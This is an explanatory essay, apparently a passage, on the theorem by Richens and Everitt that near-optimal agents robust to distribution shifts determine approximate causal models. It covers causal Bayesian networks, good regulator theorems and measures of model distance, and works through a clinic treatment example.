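# Do the causal models that agents learn converge to the true one as the agents approach optimality?

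## What is being claimed, and in what terms?

An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective, such as a doctor, a firm that sets prices, or a program that plays a game. A causal model of the agent's environment records what causes what, in enough detail to predict what would happen if someone intervened to change something. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that if an agent makes nearly the best possible decisions across a large enough range of changes to its environment, then its decisions determine an approximate causal model of that environment. The model is more accurate the less the agent loses through imperfect decisions, and it is exact for an agent that loses nothing.

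Richens and Everitt assume nothing about how the agent works or how it became good at its task, so their theorem covers a neural network, a person, or an enormous lookup table. They therefore use "learned" in an unusual sense. An agent has learned a causal model if its way of deciding is "informationally equivalent" to one, meaning that someone who knew the agent's objective and what it would do under each change to its environment could work out the causal model from that alone.

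### Where the question came from

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who helped create the modern mathematics of cause and effect, had long argued that machines need causal models to reach human-level intelligence. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts questions into three levels. The first, association, concerns what seeing one thing reveals about another, such as whether a shopper who buys toothpaste is likelier to buy floss. The second, intervention, concerns what an action would bring about, such as how doubling the price of toothpaste would affect sales. The third, counterfactuals, concerns what would have happened had someone acted differently. Information from a lower level cannot, in general, answer a question from a higher one. For example, a shop's records of weeks with high prices may not show what raising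 the price would do, because whatever led the shop to raise prices in those weeks may also have changed what customers wanted.

Pearl placed nearly all machine learning at the level of association. He also held that a machine needs a causal model to stay reliable when its environment changes, because associations do not reveal which mechanism the change affected. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the same reasoning to current large language models, on the premise that they learn only from observational data.

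The mathematics of the hierarchy is sound, but it limits only what a system can work out from observation alone, and a system that acts and sees what follows is not confined to observation. Pearl remarks, for example, that children learn the effects of interventions by playing with things. The hierarchy also does not show that good decisions require answers to causal questions. A learner might have a built-in tendency, called an inductive bias, that leads it to good decisions in new conditions without any causal knowledge. Earlier theory about transferring knowledge between environments could not rule this out, because one of its premises was that all the learner's assumptions are causal. Using such a theory to conclude that agents need causal models would be what Richens and Everitt call "proof by assumption".

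Rodney Brooks, who built mobile robots at MIT, doubted that intelligent behaviour needs much of a model at all. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) wrote that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and leaves out no detail, so a robot only has to sense it well and often enough. His first robot, Allen, treated every sonar echo as a force pushing it away and moved in the direction of the combined force. It would sit in the middle of a room until someone approached, then hurry away. Two toy cars named Tom and Jerry chased moving objects with a control program that fitted on a chip of 256 logic gates. But in a later reply to critics, quoted in a historical study that borrows the title of his best-known paper, *Intelligence without Representation*, Brooks allowed for "representations which are partial models of the world".

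In machine learning, this view survives in model-free agents, which learn what to do without an explicit component that predicts the environment. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) grant that such agents now cope with a wide range of tasks, largely as Brooks expected, but they also point to mounting evidence that some of these agents form implicit models anyway. Success without a built-in model therefore doesn't settle whether agents need one.

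Whether an agent needs a model depends on the task. Nayebi (2026), in *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety*, gives the example of a thermostat, which does its job without predicting anything. It only compares the temperature with a set point and switches the heating on or off. Nayebi points out that classical control theory showed that an agent can act optimally by using a model, which leaves open whether a quite different mechanism would work as well. Showing that a model is necessary requires finding tasks on which every agent without one fails.

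The best-known early attempt came from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a system in state S and a regulator that responds with an action R. Together, S and R determine an outcome Z. A regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of Z, a measure of how widely the outcomes scatter.

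Conant and Ashby first show that an optimal regulator always produces the same outcome in a given state. If it sometimes produced one outcome and sometimes another, shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more common would reduce the scatter of outcomes. An optimal regulator may still choose at random between actions that lead to the same outcome, but the randomness achieves nothing, so the simplest optimal regulator has exactly one action for each state, and R = h(S) for some mapping h. They call this mapping a model of the system, and draw the corollary that a brain, so far as it regulates successfully and efficiently, must form models of its surroundings.

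However, h can be almost anything. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) points out that a regulator can satisfy the theorem while taking the same action in every state. For example, suppose a valve stops all flow when shut, whatever the pressure behind it. A regulator that always keeps the valve shut makes the flow perfectly constant, and its action counts as a function of the pressure because a constant is a function of anything, but nobody would say it contains a model of the pressure. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) made the same complaint using a regulator that receives the system's state as input and just copies it to its output. He also objected that the proof gives the regulator perfect knowledge of the state, which is what a model would be needed to provide.

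Philosophers and artificial life researchers have reached much the same conclusion. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that a definition this permissive applies even to systems that use no internal model, and that the theorem therefore provides no evidence that models are needed. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a replacement theorem, which states that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having and updating beliefs about its environment. They accept that those beliefs may be trivial.

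Wentworth's own repair is more useful here. His regulator must store a summary of data about the system before it learns which of many decision problems it has to solve. Suppose the problems vary enough that any two different beliefs about the system would call for different choices in at least one of them. Then the smallest summary that still permits optimal choices contains exactly the probabilities of the system's states given the data. The variety of problems forces the regulator to keep a model. Richens and Everitt also rely on variety, but they hold the objective fixed and vary the environment, and they recover a network of causes. They present the result as "a more precise, causal good regulator theorem".

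### The terms, with a worked example

Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat patients for a disease with two conditions, X and Y, that the doctor can't observe. Each condition is either present (1) or absent (0). Half of all patients have X, and having X raises the chance of having Y from 20% to 70%. The set-up follows the example Richens and Everitt use to introduce their proof, but the numbers don't describe a real disease.

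These facts form a **causal Bayesian network**. It consists of a directed graph without cycles, in which arrows run from causes to their direct effects, and a probability table for each variable given its direct causes, or parents. The product of the tables gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(vᵢ | paᵢ),

where paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of variable i. In the example the graph is X → Y, and the probability that a patient has both conditions is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35.

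A network can fit every observed frequency and still have its arrows pointing the wrong way. Suppose someone believes that Y causes X, that 45% of patients have Y, and that X occurs in about 78% of patients with Y and 27% of those without it. This reversed network assigns each combination of X and Y exactly the same probability as the true network does, so nobody could tell the two apart from patient records alone, however many they had.

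They come apart when someone intervenes. An **intervention** is an outside change to how a variable gets its value. The simplest kind, a hard intervention, forces a variable to one value; do(X=0) removes condition X from every patient. A Bayesian network is causal if it gives the right answer for every such intervention by the truncated factorisation formula:

P(v | do(x)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ), the product running over the variables outside X, if v agrees with x; otherwise 0.

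To compute the effect of an intervention, we delete the table of each variable it sets and keep the other tables. Under do(X=0), the true network keeps its table for Y, so 20% of patients have Y. In the reversed network, Y has no causes, so 45% of patients would still have Y.

Richens and Everitt work with a somewhat larger class. A **local intervention** applies a function f to a variable's own value without consulting any other variable. Its new table adds up the old probabilities of all the values that f sends to the same place:

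P(vᵢ | paᵢ; σ) = Σ P(vᵢ′ | paᵢ), summed over every vᵢ′ with f(vᵢ′) = vᵢ.

An intervention is hard when f is constant. Another example is a flip, which gives Y to everyone who would have lacked it and removes it from everyone else, so the entries 0.2 and 0.7 become 0.8 and 0.3. The restriction to a variable's own value matters because the aim is to discover the graph. A flip makes sense whichever way the arrow between X and Y points, but an instruction to make Y depend on X in some specified way would create a cycle if Y were a cause of X, so nobody could safely give it without knowing the arrow's direction.

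A **mixture of interventions** carries out one of several interventions, chosen at random with given probabilities. The resulting distribution is the average of the distributions those interventions produce, weighted by the same probabilities. For example, a drug that removes X in a random 80% of patients and does nothing in the rest is a mixture of do(X=0) and no change. Mixtures of the four interventions that set both X and Y can produce any joint distribution over the two conditions.

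Interventions represent **distribution shifts**, which are changes in the process that generates an agent's data. Examples include moving an object within an image and adding noise to a sensor. Some real changes are not naturally described as interventions, such as the appearance of an entirely new variable, or selection effects, as when a clinic begins to see only patients who already feel ill. Richens and Everitt require the agent to cope at least with the shifts that are interventions, but they do not assume that all shifts are.

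Adding a decision node D and a utility node U to the network turns it into a **causal influence diagram**. D is the doctor's choice, 1 for treating and 0 for not treating, and U measures how well things turn out. The table below gives the utilities and the gain from treating in each case.

| X | Y | Probability | Utility if untreated | Utility if treated | Gain from treating | Probability × gain |
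|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.16 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.03 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.28 |

Treatment helps patients who have Y and harms those who do not. The last column adds up to 0.15, so without any shift the best choice is to treat, which gives an expected utility of 0.43 rather than 0.28. Treatment affects how the patient fares but does not change X or Y, so this is an **unmediated** task. If the treatment worked by curing X, the task would be **mediated**, because the decision would change a variable that utility depends on.

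A **policy** is the rule that turns what the agent observes into a decision. This doctor observes nothing about the individual patient, so the policy comes down to a probability of treating. **Regret**, written δ, is the expected utility that a policy forgoes compared with the best policy π* in the same environment:

δ = E[U under π*] − E[U under π].

Treating nobody has a regret of 0.15, and tossing a coin for each patient has a regret of 0.075.

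The optimal policy in the unshifted clinic is to treat everyone. An onlooker who knew the utilities could infer from this only that the expected gain from treatment is not negative. The reversed network gives the same value as the true one for every unshifted probability, so it has the same optimal policy.

Under do(X=0), 20% of patients have Y, so the expected gain from treating is 0.8 × (−0.4) + 0.2 × 0.6 = −0.20, and the doctor should stop. A doctor who relied on the reversed network would still expect 45% of patients to have Y, compute a gain of 0.55 × (−0.4) + 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.05, and keep treating, with a regret of 0.20. This single shift reveals an error that success in the ordinary clinic could not.

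Richens and Everitt represent all such choices with a **policy oracle**, a function that takes the description of a shift and returns the policy the agent would follow under it. The agent knows which shift has occurred but gets no chance to retrain. This is easier than coping with unannounced shifts, so any knowledge needed for the easier task is also needed for the harder one. An oracle is δ-optimal if its regret is at most δ under every shift in the set. The theorem concerns δ-optimal oracles for all mixtures of local interventions, and holds for almost all unmediated tasks in which the best decision depends on how the environment behaves.

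### Two readings of "converge"

Richens and Everitt write M for the true network and M′ for the one that an agent's policies determine, and they conclude that M′ → M as δ, the bound on regret, goes to 0. This convergence is across agents with ever lower regret, and none of them needs to learn anything for it to occur. An example would be a series of doctors, each with settled habits, whose regret under the worst shift is at most 0.1, then 0.01, then 0.001. Each doctor's policies determine an approximate network, and these networks get closer to the true one along the series.

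Richens and Everitt do not claim that a single agent's model approaches the truth as the agent goes on learning. They argue that training across many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model, but add that the incentive may not be enough, since no agent can learn a model that its training data fail to identify, meaning to single out from the alternatives. For example, a doctor who studies only records from the unshifted clinic cannot identify the true model from them. The doctor's regret in that clinic can be zero from the first day, while the regret under do(X=0) stays at 0.20 however many records arrive. If training did push regret towards zero under every shift, convergence over time would follow from convergence across agents. Whether training does so depends on the data and on how the agent learns from them.

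## When does a learned model count as close to the true causal process?

M′ → M means that some distance between the two models shrinks to zero, so the claim depends on which distance is used. Measuring distance by fit to the data isn't enough. The reversed network fits the clinic's records perfectly, yet a doctor who relies on it keeps treating under do(X=0), with a regret of 0.20.

Suppose another doctor knows that X causes Y, and knows how common X is, but believes that 60% of patients without X have Y, when the true figure is 20%. This misestimated network fits the records badly, but it correctly recommends treating everyone in the unshifted clinic. Under do(X=0), it predicts a gain from treating of 0.4 × (−0.4) + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.20, so this doctor also keeps treating and incurs the same regret of 0.20 as the first. Which of the two networks is closer to the truth depends on the measure.

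### Errors in the probabilities

Richens and Everitt measure closeness by the largest error in any conditional probability, |P′(vᵢ | paᵢ) − P(vᵢ | paᵢ)|, and their theorem bounds this error in terms of regret. For the misestimated network, the largest error is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

The reversed network takes more care, because it disagrees with the true one about which variables are parents. The true table for Y has one entry for each value of X, while the reversed network has a single entry, 0.45. The proof by Richens and Everitt suggests how to compare them. It treats each entry as the result of an experiment in which someone sets every variable except one and records how often the remaining variable takes each value. With everything else fixed, only the variable's parents make a difference, so

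P(vᵢ | do(all the other variables)) = P(vᵢ | paᵢ).

Any two networks over the same variables give predictions for these experiments, even if their arrows differ. If someone sets X to 0 or 1, the probability that Y is 1 is 20% or 70%, respectively, in the true network, but 45% in both cases in the reversed network, an error of 0.25. Setting Y to 1 leaves the probability that X is 1 at 50% in the true network but raises it to 78% in the reversed one. This error of 0.28 is the reversed network's largest, so on this measure the reversed network is closer to the truth than the misestimated one.

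### Errors in the graph

Researchers who try to recover causal structure from data often score only the graph. The structural Hamming distance (SHD) counts the pairs of variables whose connection differs between two graphs because an arrow is missing, extra or reversed. It is 1 for the reversed network and, because it ignores the parameters, 0 for the misestimated one.

SHD also weights every mistake equally. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024) points out that when the true graph has very few arrows, an empty graph can score better than one containing many of the true arrows. For example, if the true graph has ten variables and three arrows, the empty graph has an SHD of 3, while a graph with all three true arrows and four spurious ones has an SHD of 4.

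Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, proposed counting wrong conclusions instead of wrong arrows. For each ordered pair of variables i and j, they ask whether someone with the learned graph and perfect observational data would correctly compute the effect on j of setting i. If the learned graph makes j a parent of i, the computed effect is nil. Otherwise the calculation averages over the parents of i:

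P(j | do(i)) = Σ P(j | i, paᵢ) P(paᵢ).

SID counts the pairs for which this procedure gives a wrong answer under at least one set of probabilities compatible with the true graph. The reversed network implies that setting X does not change Y and that setting Y changes X. Both are false, so its SID is 2, the maximum for two variables.

In larger graphs, SHD and SID can differ widely. Peters and Bühlmann give an example with five variables in which one learned graph has a superfluous arrow and another has a reversed arrow. Both have an SHD of 1, but the first has an SID of 0 and the second an SID of 8. The superfluous arrow causes no errors because averaging over an irrelevant extra parent doesn't change the answer, at least with perfect data. In the extreme case, if no variable affects any other and the learned graph connects every pair, the SHD is the highest possible and the SID is 0.

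### Errors in the predicted effects of interventions

SID shows whether a prediction can be wrong but not by how much. *A continuous Structural Intervention Distance to compare Causal Graphs* (2023) addresses this by using the observational data as well as the two graphs. Garant and Jensen (2016), in *Evaluating Causal Models by Comparing Interventional Distributions*, go further and compare the predicted distributions themselves. They use the total variation distance,

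TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(v) − Q(v)|,

which equals the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. In their example, V₃ varies around V₁ + 0.1·V₂. Omitting the arrow from V₁ and omitting the arrow from V₂ both give an SHD of 1 and an SID of 1. But the first omission produces an error of 0.68 when someone sets V₁ to 2, and the second an error of only 0.08 when someone sets V₂ to 2.

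Garant and Jensen sum these errors over pairs of variables, setting one and looking at the other. This method can miss causes that act together. Suppose an alarm sounds when exactly one of two switches is on, and each switch is on half the time, independently of the other. Setting one switch leaves the alarm sounding half the time, so a model in which the switches have no effect passes every pairwise test. It fails only when someone sets both switches. For this reason, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, argue for comparing models under arbitrary interventions.

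*Learning and Testing Causal Models with Interventions* (Acharya, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2018) defines two models as ε-close if the total variation distance between their distributions is at most ε under every hard intervention on any subset of the observable variables. The definition covers every such intervention because we may not know in advance which ones will matter.

Checking every intervention directly is impractical. Twenty binary variables allow about 3.5 billion hard interventions, since an experimenter can set each variable to 0, set it to 1 or leave it alone. Acharya and colleagues prove that an experimenter can tell whether a network matches a hypothesised one or is more than ε away from it using far fewer interventions, a number that grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables. Their proof requires the two networks to share a graph that is not too densely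 connected, so it doesn't cover networks that differ by a reversed arrow.

The reversed network is 0.28 from the truth by this worst-case standard, and the misestimated one is 0.40. But the local interventions that Richens and Everitt consider also include flips, which change the ranking. If someone flips Y, X responds to the new value in the reversed network but stays as it was in the true network, and the total variation distance between the two predictions is 0.51. The misestimated network is at most 0.40 from the truth under any local intervention.

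Yet the doctor with the reversed network has zero regret under the flip. The true gain from treating is 0.25 and the reversed network's estimate is 0.26, so treating is the right decision by either figure. Under do(X=0) the distance is only 0.25, but the regret is 0.20. A larger error in the predicted distribution need not mean more regret, because regret depends on whether the error changes the decision.

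### Errors in the transition function

Researchers who study AI agents often call the learned model a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes the term as surprisingly ambiguous, since people apply it to video generators and learned simulators, among other things. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an estimate of the transition function P(s′ | s, a), the probability of the next state s′ given the current state s and action a, with an error of at most ε in every entry.

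In the clinic example, let the state be the current patient's conditions, and suppose that patients are unrelated and that treating one has no effect on the next. The next state then follows the joint distribution of X and Y, whatever the current state and action. The reversed network has no error on this measure, and the misestimated network has an error of 0.20. Richens and colleagues make the general point that a transition function is almost never enough to determine the direction of an arrow between two variables at the same time step. An agent could therefore have a perfect world model in their sense and still be wrong about which variable causes the other.

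A model with small absolute errors can also miss rare events. Suppose a machine has a 0.001 chance of breaking down at each step, and a model puts the chance at zero. The error is only 0.001, but over a thousand steps the model rules out a breakdown that has a 63% chance of happening. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent with some regret, or one that pursues only short sequences of goals, may not need to learn such rare transitions. This problem affects any measure based on absolute differences in probability, including the one in Richens and Everitt's theorem.

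| Measure | Reversed network | Misestimated network |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation from the observed distribution | 0 | 0.20 |
| Largest error in a conditional probability | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Structural Hamming distance | 1 | 0 |
| Structural intervention distance | 2 | 0 |
| Largest total variation, hard interventions | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Largest total variation, local interventions | 0.51 | 0.40 |
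| Largest error in the transition function | 0 | 0.20 |
| Regret under do(X=0) | 0.20 | 0.20 |

### Which measures shrink together

Some of these measures constrain each other. The experiments that define the conditional probabilities are hard interventions, so if two models are ε-close in the sense of Acharya and colleagues, no conditional probability is off by more than ε. But small errors in the conditional probabilities can add up to a larger error in the joint distribution. With ten binary variables and an error of 0.01 in each table, the joint distribution can be off by nearly 0.1. For a fixed, finite set of variables, the two distances still go to zero together. So if agents' models converge to the true one in Richens and Everitt's sense, their predictions of the effect of every intervention on those variables also converge to the true effects. Convergence in the transition function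 doesn't guarantee this, since a series of agents could approach the true transition function while all their models had the same causal arrow backwards.

Errors in a graph, unlike errors in probabilities, are whole numbers. Suppose a true arrow changes the probability of its effect by only 0.01. A model that omits only this arrow has an SHD of 1, even though it can still have every probability right to within 0.01. The graph that Richens and Everitt recover from an imperfect agent may omit weak arrows in this way. But in any one environment the weakest arrow has a fixed strength, so once the numerical errors are small enough to reveal it, the graph is exactly right, even if the probabilities are still slightly off.

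A learned model can match the true process under every intervention and still answer some causal questions wrongly. Suppose half of all patients recover whether or not they take a certain pill. In one model the pill does nothing. In another it cures everyone who would otherwise have stayed ill and harms everyone who would otherwise have recovered. Both models predict 50% recovery with or without the pill, but they differ on whether a patient who took it and recovered would have recovered anyway. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes the environment by a structural causal model, which can answer such counterfactual questions because it makes each variable a function of its causes and of unobserved background factors. A causal Bayesian network does not contain that information, so proving that a learned model converges to the true network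 does not show that it answers counterfactual questions correctly.

### Models with coarser variables

The measures described so far compare models that have the same variables, but useful models often have far fewer variables than the system they describe. Beckers and colleagues give the example of El Niño, a recurrent warming of the equatorial Pacific. A detailed model has variables for wind speed and sea surface temperature at many grid points, while a coarse model has one variable for the overall wind pattern and one for the overall temperature pattern.

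To compare the two, Beckers and colleagues use a function τ that turns each detailed state into a coarse one. It also fixes which coarse intervention, if any, corresponds to each detailed intervention. There are then two ways to predict the coarse result of changing the winds:

1. Make the change in the detailed model, work out the temperatures, and use τ to summarise them.
2. Translate the change into a coarse intervention and work out the result in the coarse model.

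If both routes always agree, the coarse model is an exact abstraction, a notion developed in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018). If their results never differ by more than α, it is a τ-α approximate abstraction. For probabilistic models, α limits the difference averaged over background conditions, under the intervention that makes this average largest. The user chooses how to measure the difference between two coarse states, because researchers may care about different errors, such as errors in predicting height rather than gender.

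The treatment example could have the same problem. Suppose condition X comes in two equally common forms, A and B, and 50% of patients with form A have Y, compared with 90% of those with form B. The average is 70%, as in the original table, so the network with a single variable X still fits the clinic's records. But do(X=1) is now ambiguous, because it doesn't specify which form patients are given. If an intervention gave everyone form A, 50% would have Y, and if it gave everyone form B, 90% would. The network's prediction of 70% would be off by 20 percentage points in either case, but it would be right for an intervention that gave each form to half the patients.

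Beckers and colleagues use room temperature to illustrate the problem. In principle, someone could set a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but no ordinary heater works like that. They therefore also define a distance that weights each detailed way of carrying out a coarse intervention by how likely it is, so unlikely ones count for little.

Accuracy at the detailed level does not guarantee accuracy at the coarse one. Suppose a detailed model predicts sea temperature to within a tenth of a degree, and the coarse variable records only whether the temperature exceeds some threshold. Near the threshold, a tiny error can put the coarse variable in the wrong state. Beckers and colleagues therefore include a factor for how much τ magnifies errors when they bound the error from approximating first and abstracting afterwards.

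Later researchers have applied these ideas to neural networks, with the network as the detailed model and a simple algorithm as the coarse one. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses interchange interventions, which replace part of a network's internal activity on one input with the activity from another input. It scores the abstraction by how often the network's output then matches the algorithm's prediction. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) combines several causal models to try to get a closer match. These scores measure how well a model describes the network, not how well it describes the network's environment.

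### The true model depends on the variables

Some choices of variables allow no true causal Bayesian network. Suppose X and Y had no effect on each other but shared a genetic cause. The clinic's records would show the two conditions occurring together, yet removing either would leave the other unchanged. In a network with only X and Y, an arrow in either direction would imply an effect that does not exist, and having no arrow would imply that the conditions are unrelated. Adding the gene as a third variable solves the problem.

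Richens and Everitt therefore require a set of variables that includes all common causes, whether or not the agent can observe them. They hold that such a set always exists, based on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that every statistical association has a causal explanation. Their "true" model is the network over this set, and their theorem recovers the part of it that can affect utility.

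But more than one set of variables can qualify. If do(X=1) always gives the two forms of X, A and B, in equal proportions, the network with a single variable X is true, and so is a finer network that distinguishes A from B. Which network an agent's policies determine depends on the range of shifts the agent can handle. A policy oracle receives descriptions of shifts, and these refer to particular variables. If the agent handles every shift in the two-valued X and in Y, its policies determine the coarse network. If it also handles shifts that turn form A into form B, they determine the finer one, with 0.5 and 0.9 in place of 0.7. As regret falls, the agents' models approach the true network at the level of detail of the shifts the agents can handle.

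## Why do an optimal agent's choices determine the true causal model?

Recovery is exact when the agent has no regret. Richens and Everitt prove this in their Theorem 1 with a procedure that an onlooker could in principle carry out. The onlooker knows the environment's variables, the utility function, and the agent's optimal policy under every mixture of local interventions, but has no data on the variables. This is enough to determine the causal graph and the joint distribution over all ancestors of utility in almost all environments, the exceptions being those with exact numerical coincidences.

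A variable is an ancestor of utility if a chain of arrows leads from it to U. The chain may pass through the decision, so a test result that the doctor reads is an ancestor even if it has no effect on the patient's health. A scar that affects neither the patient's health nor anything the doctor sees is not an ancestor, and the onlooker learns nothing about it.

The theorem also requires the task to be unmediated, a restriction that *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) later removed. Finally, the best policy must depend on how the environment behaves, which implies that no decision is best in every possible state.

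### Measuring a gain with yes-or-no answers

Suppose the onlooker wants to know how common Y is once nobody has X. Call this unknown probability p. Under do(X=0), the expected gain from treating is

G = (1 − p) × (−0.4) + p × 0.6 = p − 0.4.

The onlooker could solve this for p if they knew G, but they can learn only the sign of G from the doctor's policy. The doctor treats nobody under do(X=0), so G is negative and p is below 0.4.

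To find the size of G, the onlooker mixes the shift of interest with a reference intervention that sets every variable to a value, such that the doctor's current decision would be wrong. Such an intervention exists because no decision is best in every state, and the onlooker can find it from the utility table alone. Here do(X=0, Y=1) works. Because it fixes every variable, the gain from treating under it is exactly the 0.6 in the table.

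Now let a random fraction q of patients undergo do(X=0), and the rest do(X=0, Y=1). The expected gain from treating is

q × G + (1 − q) × 0.6.

This is a straight line in q. It is positive at q = 0, where the doctor treats everyone, and negative at q = 1, where the doctor treats no one. It therefore crosses zero exactly once, at the **indifference point** q_crit. In general, if G′ is the known gain under the reference intervention,

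q_crit = 1 / (1 − G/G′), and therefore G = G′ × (1 − 1/q_crit).

In the example, an optimal doctor switches at q_crit = 0.75, so G = 0.6 × (1 − 4/3) = −0.2 and p = 0.2. We can check this with 100 patients at the indifference point. Treating the 75 who undergo do(X=0) loses an expected 75 × 0.2 = 15 units of utility, and treating the other 25 gains 25 × 0.6 = 15.

Richens and Everitt locate the indifference point by drawing values of q at random between 0 and 1 and recording how often the agent makes the decision that suits the reference intervention. As the number of draws grows, this share approaches q_crit. After 1,000 draws, the estimate in the example would typically be off by about 0.014. Repeatedly halving the interval that contains q_crit would bring the error below 0.001 in only ten queries.

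With more than two decisions available, the agent may switch more than once as q rises. The expected utility of each decision is still a straight line in q, so the agent never returns to a decision it has abandoned, and the onlooker needs to see only the first switch. For example, suppose the doctor could also prescribe a mild drug that improves on no treatment by 0.1 for every patient. The doctor would then switch from the full treatment to the mild drug at q = 0.625, where 0.6 − 0.8q equals 0.1. The same calculation, applied to the difference between those two decisions, again gives p = 0.2.

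### Recovering the whole network

With two binary conditions, the onlooker needs four such measurements, one for each way of setting one condition and leaving the other alone.

| Shift | Doctor's decision | Reference intervention | Gain under reference | q_crit | Gain under shift | Recovered probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| do(X=0) | Do not treat | do(X=0, Y=1) | 0.6 | 3/4 | −0.2 | P(Y=1) = 0.2 |
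| do(X=1) | Treat | do(X=1, Y=0) | −0.2 | 2/7 | 0.5 | P(Y=1) = 0.7 |
| do(Y=0) | Do not treat | do(X=0, Y=1) | 0.6 | 2/3 | −0.3 | P(X=1) = 0.5 |
| do(Y=1) | Treat | do(X=0, Y=0) | −0.4 | 4/11 | 0.7 | P(X=1) = 0.5 |

Setting X changes how common Y is, from 20% to 70%, but setting Y doesn't change X, so the graph is X → Y. The recovered probabilities also fill in both tables, and multiplying the tables gives the joint distribution, so the onlooker has reconstructed the true network without examining any patients.

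The mixtures are essential to this. Each condition can be left alone, set to 0, set to 1, or flipped, which gives 16 combinations of local interventions. Suppose a doctor wrongly believes that X and Y are unrelated, with X in 50% of patients and Y in 35%. This doctor still makes the best decision under all 16 combinations, because the doctor's estimate of the gain from treating always has the right sign. The error changes the decision only under a mixture. For example, if 80% of patients undergo do(X=0) and 20% undergo do(X=0, Y=1), the true gain from treating is −0.04, but the doctor estimates it at 0.08 and treats everyone.

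### Working back to remote causes

So far, every unknown variable has appeared in the utility function. To reach variables further back, Richens and Everitt start from the direct causes of utility and work backwards from effect to cause. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* gives the intuition that an agent that keeps utility high despite disturbances must account for how utility depends on its direct causes, then for what affects those causes, and so on.

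For example, suppose half of all patients smoke (Z=1), and that X occurs in 70% of smokers and 30% of non-smokers, or 50% of patients overall. Smoking affects Y only through X, and the doctor's utility doesn't depend directly on smoking. The onlooker first measures how common X is with Z and Y fixed. The indifference point implies a gain of 0.66 under do(Z=0, Y=1) and 0.74 under do(Z=1, Y=1). With Y present, the gain is 0.6 for patients without X and 0.8 for those with it, so X occurs in 30% of patients under the first intervention and 70% under the second. Since X changes with Z, Z is a parent of X. Y does not change with Z when X is fixed, so there is no arrow from Z to Y.

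Next the onlooker sets Y to 1 and leaves both Z and X alone. The measured gain is now 0.70. It must be an average of 0.74 for smokers and 0.66 for non-smokers, weighted by how common smoking is:

P(Z=1) = (0.70 − 0.66) / (0.74 − 0.66) = 0.5.

The general step has the same form. Suppose a chain of arrows runs from a variable C_k through C_{k−1}, …, C_1 to utility, and the onlooker already knows the tables of every variable in the chain after C_k. They fix all the variables outside the chain. If C_k has more than two values, they also apply a local intervention that keeps one value, c′, and turns all the others into a single alternative, c″. This leaves one unknown:

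P(c′ | pa_k) = (Q − β(c″)) / (β(c′) − β(c″)).

Q is the difference in expected utility between two decisions, which the onlooker gets from an indifference point. β(c) is the same difference when C_k has the value c, which the onlooker computes from the tables already recovered. By repeating the step for other values of C_k and other settings of the fixed variables, the onlooker fills in the whole table for C_k. The fixed variables that make a difference to C_k are its parents. Variables further along the chain cannot be parents of C_k, because an arrow back from any of them would create a cycle.

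The number of measurements grows quickly with the number of variables. An onlooker who knows nothing about the graph may have to try every setting of the other variables for each variable, which takes four measurements for two binary variables and about 10.5 million for twenty. So although the proof shows that optimal choices determine the network, it does not provide a practical way to extract a large one. Ceriscioli and Mohan's algorithm can use prior causal knowledge, which could make some of the measurements unnecessary.

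### Variables that matter only as evidence

Some variables affect utility only by informing the agent. Suppose the doctor sees the result of a test, T, which is positive for 75% of patients with Y. The result has no effect on the patient's health, so it does not appear in the utility table, and the onlooker cannot learn about it with the method used for smoking. But the doctor's response to a positive result depends on how reliable the test is, so the onlooker can use that response to learn about the test.

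To find out how often the test detects Y, the onlooker can mix do(X=1, Y=1) with the reference intervention do(X=1, Y=0, T=1), which gives patients a positive result although they don't have Y. They then look only at what the doctor does after a positive result. An optimal doctor is indifferent between treating and not treating when do(X=1, Y=1) has a weight of 1/4. Among 400 patients, 100 then have both conditions, and 75 of these test positive. Treating those 75 gains 75 × 0.8 = 60. The other 300 also test positive, and treating them loses 300 × 0.2 = 60. If the test never missed a case, the indifference point would be 1/5 instead. The onlooker can therefore calculate the detection rate of 75% from the indifference point. They can then work backwards as before, for instance to find out whether the age of the test kit affects the result.

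For this part of the proof, the onlooker must see how the agent would act with all its other observations hidden, and the search for remote causes requires hiding every observation. Richens and Everitt count such masking as a local intervention, but *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* disputes this. Masking changes what the decision depends on, and fixing the hidden variable at a constant isn't equivalent, because that would also change anything else the variable affects. For example, if fever is both a clue for the doctor and a danger to the patient, bringing everyone's temperature down to normal would remove the danger as well as the clue. The objection seems right as a matter of definition. The proof still works if we add masking to the shifts the agent must handle, but this requires more of the agent.

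### Why the recovered model is the true one

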